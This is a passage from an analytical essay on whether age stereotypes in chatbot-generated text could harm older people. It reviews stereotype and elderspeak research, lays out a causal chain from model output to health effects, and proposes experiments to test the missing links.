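So anyone who uses the theory as a reason to worry about this text needs a further argument, possibly that praise in one area doesn't make up for a low expectation in another. In a 2009 paper that Hong and Choi cite, Levy and Erica Leifheit-Limson found that stereotypes affected older people more when they concerned the ability that the researchers tested. If the same holds for generated text, praise for an older reader's wisdom would not protect her ambition, and we should look for harm in the goals that readers set themselves rather than in their memory. But GPT-4o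 mostly mentions drive less often, and it is unclear whether an omission has the same effect as an insult.

Readers may also take a description as advice. Rasset and colleagues distinguish beliefs about what older people are like from beliefs about what they should do. They cite research in which the belief that older people should stay active was associated with higher life satisfaction, and the belief that they should step aside for others was associated with lower satisfaction. GPT-4o's remark that priorities might shift away from career ambitions is a description, but a 70-year-old woman thinking of starting a business may read it as a suggestion that she shouldn't.

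We also know rather little about how stereotypes affect happiness, as opposed to illness. Rasset and colleagues complain that researchers often treat the absence of depression as well-being. They mention a review of ten programmes that tried to change age stereotypes, of which only three measured "psychological well-being", and two of those used depression scales.

### Patronising speech and unwelcome compliments

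Hong and Choi's better argument relies on studies in which positive stereotypes provoked negative emotions, and on others suggesting that people are less on guard against flattering stereotypes. Much of this research concerned racial stereotypes, such as the belief that Black people are naturally athletic. Older people may react the same way to being called "wise", or they may simply enjoy it.

Some evidence comes from older people's reactions to elderspeak, the simplified, sing-song way in which some people talk to them, often with endearments such as "dear". In 2009 Kristine Williams and colleagues analysed recordings of staff caring for nursing-home residents with dementia. The probability that residents would resist care was 0.55 when staff used elderspeak and 0.26 when they spoke normally. Part of this difference may arise because staff use elderspeak more with residents who are already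 upset.

In an experiment published in 2015, Jessica Hehman and Daphne Bugental gave younger and older adults instructions for a mental task in either a patronising or a normal style. They reported that the patronising style lowered older adults' performance and raised their levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, more than it did for younger adults. This is some of the best evidence that kindly condescension can harm older people.

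All this concerns how people talk to someone, whereas GPT-4o's descriptions are about a third person. It would apply directly to a chatbot that patronised its older users. GPT-4o's use of "dear" and "loved" in messages to seniors about energy policy hints that some chatbots might do this. *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) also gives examples in which a model used "honey", "kid" and "my dear", but there the model was playing an old person talking to a young one, so the condescension was towards the young person. Both studies gave the model the reader's age, which a chatbot often doesn't have.

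### What happens to people who read it

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on readers directly by randomly assigning 80 younger adults to discuss ageing with either a language model or a person. In both groups, the discussion partner presented content generated earlier that combined benevolent ageism with praise for older people's competence. The researchers then measured participants' attitudes with warmth and competence ratings and a scale of ageism. They measured willingness to help older people with a test of how participants weigh their own interests against another person's and a game in which an onlooker can punish unfair treatment. Language models influenced both attitudes and willingness to help more than people did.

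This suggests that readers don't ignore a chatbot's opinions about older people. But the conference abstract omits effect sizes and whether attitudes became better or worse. Either is possible, since someone could conclude that older people are more capable but also need more protection. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. Both groups received the same sort of content, so the comparison shows the effect of who delivered it, not of the stereotype itself.

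According to Sojib and colleagues, the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues also found that ageist statements may influence people's attitudes more when they appear to come from AI. The two studies share authors, so it is safest not to count them as independent. Both concern younger people's attitudes, not older people's health.

There is one large survey of older people. *Modeling the Role of AI Bias on Aging Anxiety* (2025) uses answers from 1,483 older adults to examine whether the ageism they see in generative AI is linked to their anxiety about ageing through ageism in their own lives. A survey like this can't show that AI makes people anxious, because anxious people may be quicker to notice ageism, whether in a chatbot's text or elsewhere.

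### From a model's output to harm

For generated text to damage an older reader's health in the way Levy's theory describes, five things have to happen:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A model describes older people as less capable or less driven | Good for GPT-4o, some for DeepSeek, unknown for the leading models of late 2026 |
| Older people read such text often | None reported by the audits |
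| It gives them a worse view of old age than they would otherwise have | None for older readers; one small experiment and a related paper on younger people |
| They apply that view to themselves | Correlations in five societies, but nothing on generated text |
| Their behaviour, stress or health gets worse | Long-term associations and short-term experiments, but nothing on generated text |

The third link is the weakest. An older reader has already seen decades of jokes, films and birthday cards about old age. A chatbot's text would have to differ from all that to change her mind, and may at most confirm what she already believes.

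The effect also weakens at each step of a chain like this. Suppose a month of chatbot text worsens readers' view of old age by 0.2 standard deviations, half of that change carries over to how they see their own ageing, and each standard deviation of change there alters health by 0.1 standard deviations. The effect on health is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01 standard deviations. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why anyone is unlikely to observe the whole chain at once. An experiment would need about 157,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. A harm or benefit this small would be negligible for any one reader but might add up across hundreds of millions of users.

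Such text could also harm older people by changing how others treat them, which doesn't depend on Levy's theory. A daughter might read that people of 80 are cautious and vulnerable, and decide that her father shouldn't drive. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is most relevant here, since it tested younger adults and included helping behaviour. But it used a laboratory game, and whether its results apply to decisions about real parents and patients remains to be shown. Harm through other people seems more likely to matter than harm through older readers' own beliefs, because a single decision by a relative or an employer can do considerable damage without any gradual change in the older person's self-image.

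### How to test the missing links

Researchers could test the third and fourth links with a fairly ordinary experiment modeled on *How do older characters featured in short videos*. That study of 480 Chinese TikTok users aged 55 to 69 varied whether the older characters in videos seemed warm or cold and competent or incompetent, and measured viewers' stereotype threat and empathy. A study of that size can detect a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations between the competent and incompetent versions.

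For generated text, researchers could randomly assign people over 65 to read one of three things:

- a chatbot's ordinary descriptions of people their age;
- the same descriptions, edited so that older people have as many plans and ambitions as 30-year-olds;
- text of the same length about something unrelated to age.

Comparing the first two groups would show whether the missing ambition matters. Comparing the first and third would show whether the ordinary text, which also contains praise, does harm or good overall. Half of each group should believe that a person wrote the text, since readers may react to the AI label more than to the words. Younger adults should also read the descriptions of 70-year-olds. If Levy is right about self-relevance, the descriptions should affect older readers' views of themselves more than younger readers' views of themselves.

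The researchers should measure how readers see their own ageing, and also something they do, such as whether they sign up for a difficult course or choose the harder of two puzzles. Asking whether they liked the text would not be enough. Dewan and colleagues recommend involving older adults in judging models but warn that some may have internalised ageism, so a reader might approve of a description because she already believes it. However, if a researcher counts both complaints and approval as signs of harm, no opinion could count as evidence against it, a problem that measuring behaviour avoids.

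One reading session may be too short to change a lifelong belief, so a second study should last several months. Participants would use a chatbot for their own purposes, and the researchers would randomly vary how it wrote about age and how it addressed them. *Ageism in a health-related context* (Ng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined the physiological, psychological and behavioural effects of subtle age discrimination on older adults, and the chatbot study could measure the same kinds of outcomes. The researchers could also use the chat logs to count how often older users receive text about old age, which is the evidence missing for the second link.
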